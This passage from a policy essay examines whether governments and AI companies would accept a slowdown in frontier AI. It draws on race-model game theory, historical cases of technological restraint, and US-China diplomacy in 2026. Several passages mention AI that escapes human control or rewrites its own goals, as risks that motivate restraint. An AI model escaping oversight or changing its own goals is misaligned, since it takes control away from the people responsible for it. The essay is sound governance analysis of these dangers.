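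Supporters of a single project can reply that each additional developer adds another chance of catastrophe. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. But the risks are not independent, because the projects use similar methods. If they all shared the same flaw, five would be little more dangerous than one. The argument for merging is therefore stronger if the danger comes mainly from carelessness at individual projects than if it comes from methods that everyone uses.

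No close precedent settles the question, and Forethought's analysis predates the acceleration of 2026. That acceleration makes races more dangerous, but it also increases what a single project could do with a monopoly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores a joint project run by several countries. Such a project could stop one president from controlling the technology, but it would need strong checks among its members, since there might be no outside developer able to challenge it.

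## Whether powerful actors would resist a delay

A joint project, a treaty or a national limit on the pace of AI development would need the support of the people who run companies and governments. Most of them gain something from fast progress, but advanced AI might also take away their power, so speed is not always in their interest.

### What companies, states and leaders want

AI companies want to earn revenue and lead the field. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its competitors. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Altman said OpenAI's slower development in 2026 put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

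Companies that supply the AI industry have just as strong a reason to want the boom to continue. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, invests much of its cash in cloud providers and AI laboratories. When Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive on 12 November 2026, its shares fell more than 12%, a loss of about $500 billion in market value, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). On those figures, Huang's 3.6% stake lost about $18 billion. Investors were reacting to his departure rather than a slowdown in AI, but a long pause in AI development would threaten the same wealth.

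States want security, and each fears what a rival might do with better AI. They also want growth. Trump regards the industry as an engine for the American stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks Xi Jinping sees AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, 2026).

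Leaders want credit, which they can get from a treaty as well as from a stock market boom. Altman appealed to this motive in September when he told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. But a president can claim credit for an agreement on the day he announces it, even if it has no substance. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and he would get credit for a boom before then, while much of the harm from rushing AI might come later.

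Fear of losing power might instead lead leaders to support a delay. An AI that escaped human control would take power from presidents and party leaders as well as from everyone else, and one that stayed under control might make the head of a company more powerful than the government. Xi said at the Washington summit in September that AI must always remain under human control, a remark that ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) called conciliatory. It was probably also self-interested, since his party tolerates no rival centre of power.

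How much this fear matters depends on how secure a ruler feels. In Bostrom's models, healthy young people have time to wait for a safer launch, while dying people don't. Similarly, a leader who expects to stay in power for 20 years has a lot to lose from a gamble on AI. A leader who expects to lose power soon, or a company that is falling behind, may want to take that gamble.

### A race between two players

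A simple example shows when two rivals would keep an agreement to go slowly. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 1 to each side, that sharing the benefits is worth s, and that a catastrophe is worth 0. Slow development still carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, so keeping the agreement is worth 0.95s. If one side cheats, it wins the race but runs a risk r of catastrophe, so cheating is worth 1 − r. Both sides keep the agreement only if

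0.95s ≥ 1 − r

If each side values the shared outcome half as much as winning alone (s = 0.5), restraint holds only when racing carries a risk of more than 52%. If s is 0.8, a risk of 24% is enough.

The players' choices depend on how dangerous they believe racing is. AP reports that in 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. If that were the risk of racing, somebody with his beliefs would keep the agreement when sharing is worth 80% as much as winning (s = 0.8) but break it when sharing is worth half as much (s = 0.5). Somebody who thought racing no more dangerous than going slowly would cheat unless sharing was worth as much as winning.

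Restraint also requires trust. If s = 0.8 and the racing risk is 40%, each side does better by holding back, provided the other does too. A side that holds back while the other cheats gets nothing, whereas if both race, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.3. Each side therefore has to be at least 65% sure that the other will hold back before doing so is the better choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

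Inspections lower the expected value of cheating. Let d be the chance that the other side detects cheating early enough to start racing too. If it does, each side has an even chance of winning and the loser gets nothing, so cheating is worth (1 − r)(1 − d/2). The table shows how dangerous racing must be for the agreement to hold.

| Chance of detecting cheating | Sharing worth 0.5 | Sharing worth 0.8 |
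|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 24% |
| 25% | 46% | 13% |
| 50% | 37% | holds at any risk |
| 80% | 21% | holds at any risk |
| 100% | 5% | holds at any risk |

Detecting a secret project helps even though nobody punishes the cheat, because a cheat who is caught loses the head start. But inspectors have to find the project early, since finding it after the cheat has won doesn't help.

Sharing the benefits generously can partly replace inspections. At s = 0.8, a 50% chance of detecting cheating is enough to keep the agreement stable, while at s = 0.5 detection must be nearly certain unless racing is very dangerous. Negotiators who cannot agree on inspections could therefore make a deal more stable by offering the other side more of what AI produces.

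### What published race models add

In the two-player example, each side either races or holds back. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead lets each team choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each team also has a level of skill, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0.

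When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by cutting corners and would prefer that to losing.

| Leader's advantage in skill (Δ) | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
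| 0.5 | 50% | none |

Low enmity between teams has much the same effect as a large shared benefit in the two-player example, because a team that does not mind losing has little reason to take risks. A large lead also makes the race safer, which supports the argument for keeping America well ahead. More teams can make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together.

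The paper's most surprising result is that knowing the teams' skills can increase the danger. Two teams with e = 1 and skills spread evenly between 0 and 1 face a 50% risk when neither team knows anyone's skill. When both teams know both skills, the average risk is 67%, because teams that learn they are close in skill cut their precautions sharply.

This complicates the case for AI companies being more open about their unreleased models. But the agreement in the two-player example depends on knowing whether a rival is keeping its promise, which is different from knowing how capable the rival is. Inspectors who could confirm that a data centre was idle, without revealing how good its owner's models were, would provide the benefit with less of the danger.

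*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models how the length of the race affects the need for regulation. In the model, when a developer can reach supremacy soon, those who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, and regulation may be needed. When supremacy is far off, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules could do harm. The acceleration of 2026 makes the short race the more relevant case.

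The models give different results on whether mutual restraint can last because they assume different risks for a side that races alone. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, each side always has an incentive to race, because the risk of disaster counts only when both do. If a lone racer also ran a 40% risk of a catastrophe worth 0, its expected payoff would fall from 4 points to 2.4, less than the 3 it would get if both sides held back, and neither side would want to break a mutual agreement. Assuming that a lone racer also risks catastrophe seems better for superintelligence, since a developer that hurries can lose control of its AI even if nobody else is racing.

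But all these models treat a country as a single player with one view of the danger. In 2026 the heads of American AI companies and the president disagreed in public about whether there was any danger.

### Technologies that people have held back

People have held back valuable technologies before. In the most striking case Grace gives, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although this common bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though they made no explicit agreement to hold back. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

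Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

These cases are only partly like AI. The table compares some of those on Grace's list by how much a country could gain by carrying on while others stopped. The last column is a rough judgement.

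| Technology | How people held it back | Gain from carrying on alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccines | A national regulator banned human trials | Health benefits, but no power over others |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers organised a moratorium, then agreed on guidelines | Small during a short pause |
| Human cloning and gene editing of babies | National laws and widespread disapproval | Small, or decades away |
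| Nuclear power | Safety rules and public opposition | Cheaper or more secure energy |
| Biological weapons | A treaty of 1972 | Uncertain, but the Soviet Union thought it worth cheating |
| Nuclear weapons | A treaty that keeps most countries from acquiring them | Very large |

Restraint was easiest where a country would gain little power by abandoning it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them for years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected, but it let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. None of these cases shows a leading power giving up a technology that it believed would make it dominant.

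An earlier attempt to control nuclear weapons resembles the situation in AI more closely. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed putting nuclear technology under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Grace's answer to the argument from incentives is that leaders would have no reason to race to build a misaligned superintelligence if they came to believe it would kill them too. They would no more need a treaty than people need one to stop them eating sand. In the two-player example, a high enough r does make restraint stable. But leaders disagree about the risk, and those who doubt it still have a reason to race.

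AI also differs from most of these technologies because its developers are already earning money from it and competing hard. It is easier to forgo a technology with few customers than to slow one that more than a billion people use.

### September 2026: calls and refusals

Before September, governments had mostly agreed to talk about AI. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In June Trump signed an executive order that let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, as Garekar reports.

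The pressure for a slower pace came from inside the industry. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. After Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, rivals including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated agreement. Huang disagreed and dismissed the risks as overblown.

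Trump refused the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but that the people asking for them were bringing up things that would not happen. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ. The same day he phoned Huang, who was speaking at a conference and put him on loudspeaker. Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress, Forlini reports.

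China's government also rejected the call on 14 September. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. Two days later the state-run *Global Times* quoted Chinese experts who saw little difference between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not. They thought both groups wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had given this view some support by saying that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

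The two-player example helps to explain China's response. A slowdown that preserved America's lead and its controls on chip exports would give China a smaller share of the benefits. If the deal were worth 0.8 to America and 0.5 to China, America would keep it at a racing risk of 24%, but China would want to break it unless the risk was above 52%. But a country that is behind cannot be sure of winning if it cheats. If China's chance of winning were 60%, and losing were worth nothing, a risk of about 21% would be enough to keep it in the deal. China therefore refused partly because of the terms, and it might have responded differently to an offer that loosened the chip controls, which Amodei opposes.

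### From an incident channel to "joint guardrails"

The US and Chinese governments publicly rejected a slowdown while their officials were negotiating. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Their governments agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*) called these talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

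Trump lowered expectations before Xi arrived in Washington that week. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents, but it did not slow anyone's AI development. The White House promised another exchange by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

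Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. The ministry was vaguer about Trump's claim that Xi liked his new name for AI, "super intelligence", saying only that it respected the American wording. This is a small matter, but it shows why we should be cautious about an agreement that only one side has described.

Four days after the summit ended, Trump met the heads of the leading American companies, who signed the voluntary accord on monitoring and auditing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

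Trump's language changed on 20 November, when he told reporters after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

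The same day, Bessent described one specific agreement between the two presidents, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi had made a narrower agreement with Joe Biden that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

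The change has several possible explanations. KJZZ mentions a growing number of technology outages in America, which led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and says voters in both parties oppose unlimited data centres. Trump may also want the credit, since he said at the same press conference that he hoped for a Nobel Peace Prize. If the outages made him take the danger more seriously, his position could last. If he mainly wanted a success to announce, he already has one, and he has less to gain from the hard work of agreeing on terms.

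Events since then favour the more sceptical reading. The Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and He do not seem to have held the follow-up meeting on AI at the November summit in Shenzhen, and the status of the dialogue and the incident channel is unclear. By early December neither government had published any terms for the guardrails.

### Nvidia, Congress and voters

Nvidia's interests differ from those of the companies that train frontier models. Anthropic can gain from a slowdown if its rivals slow down too, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to keep advanced chips from China. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a long slowdown, and export controls keep it out of a large market. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, has therefore had reason to oppose both, and he has close ties to Trump.

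Huang's position weakened in the autumn after he admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, after Trump lobbied it directly. The affair has strengthened support in both parties for tighter controls on chip exports. Those controls would slow China, but they would do little to slow frontier AI development in America and could even help it by leaving more chips for American companies.

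Congress has discussed stronger measures without passing any. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, Josh Hawley had a safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. None of these proposals had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed the leaders of Congress to hold a vote on their bill.

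After the elections of 3 November, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump. A law is therefore realistic if Trump tolerates it, but if he fights it, many Republicans would have to vote against him.

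Lau and colleagues report that several incoming committee leaders oppose a special committee on AI because it would reduce their own authority. Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks. Omni also reports that the proposals now before lawmakers include a ban on recursive self-improvement without human involvement.

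Voters have given politicians a reason to act, but it is unclear what they want done. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined the two subjects, but many communities object to data centres because of noise and pollution, and their residents may have no opinion about superintelligence. Stopping enough data centres would still slow AI, whatever the voters' motives. Trump continues to support building them and says he will penalise companies that build them abroad.

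### Words and binding acts

The next table lists the main steps of 2026 in order, and separates what people announced from what they have to do.

| Step | What it requires | Whom it slows |
|---|---|---|
| June: ban on two Anthropic models | A legal order, in force for about two weeks | One American company |
| August to December: company pauses and waiting periods | Only what each company decides for itself | The companies that adopt them |
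| September: US-China incident channel | Notice of incidents, once both sides define them | Nobody |
| September: White House accord | Voluntary monitoring and audits | Nobody so far |
| 16 November: new chip restrictions | Legal limits on sales and on renting chips abroad | China |
| 20 November: human role in military decisions | No published terms | Nobody so far |
| 20 November: "joint guardrails" | No published terms | Nobody so far |
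| Bills in Congress | Nothing until they become law | Nobody so far |

Both legally binding steps relied on export controls, one applied to a single company and the other to a rival state. The US government is therefore willing to delay some AI, but it has not yet accepted a binding delay for the American industry as a whole. The race models would predict this from a government that values winning and doubts the danger.

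The companies have done more than the governments, since they gave something up by pausing. Besides delaying its training, OpenAI asked about a quarter of its production engineers to concentrate on safety, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. But a company can reverse such a decision whenever a competitor gets too close.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The accord may soon be easier to judge, because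 outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines. But it contains no penalty for missing them, and a company could meet them all without slowing down.

China rejects a slowdown, but its position still leaves room for agreement. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the market and evidence to set the pace, but he also wants mandatory incident reporting and a common definition of incidents.

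Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's speed limit and with the proposals in Congress to ban unsupervised self-improvement. A narrow agreement on that kind of system would require less of China than a general slowdown, which would keep it in second place, but the narrow agreement would be hard to apply. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits.
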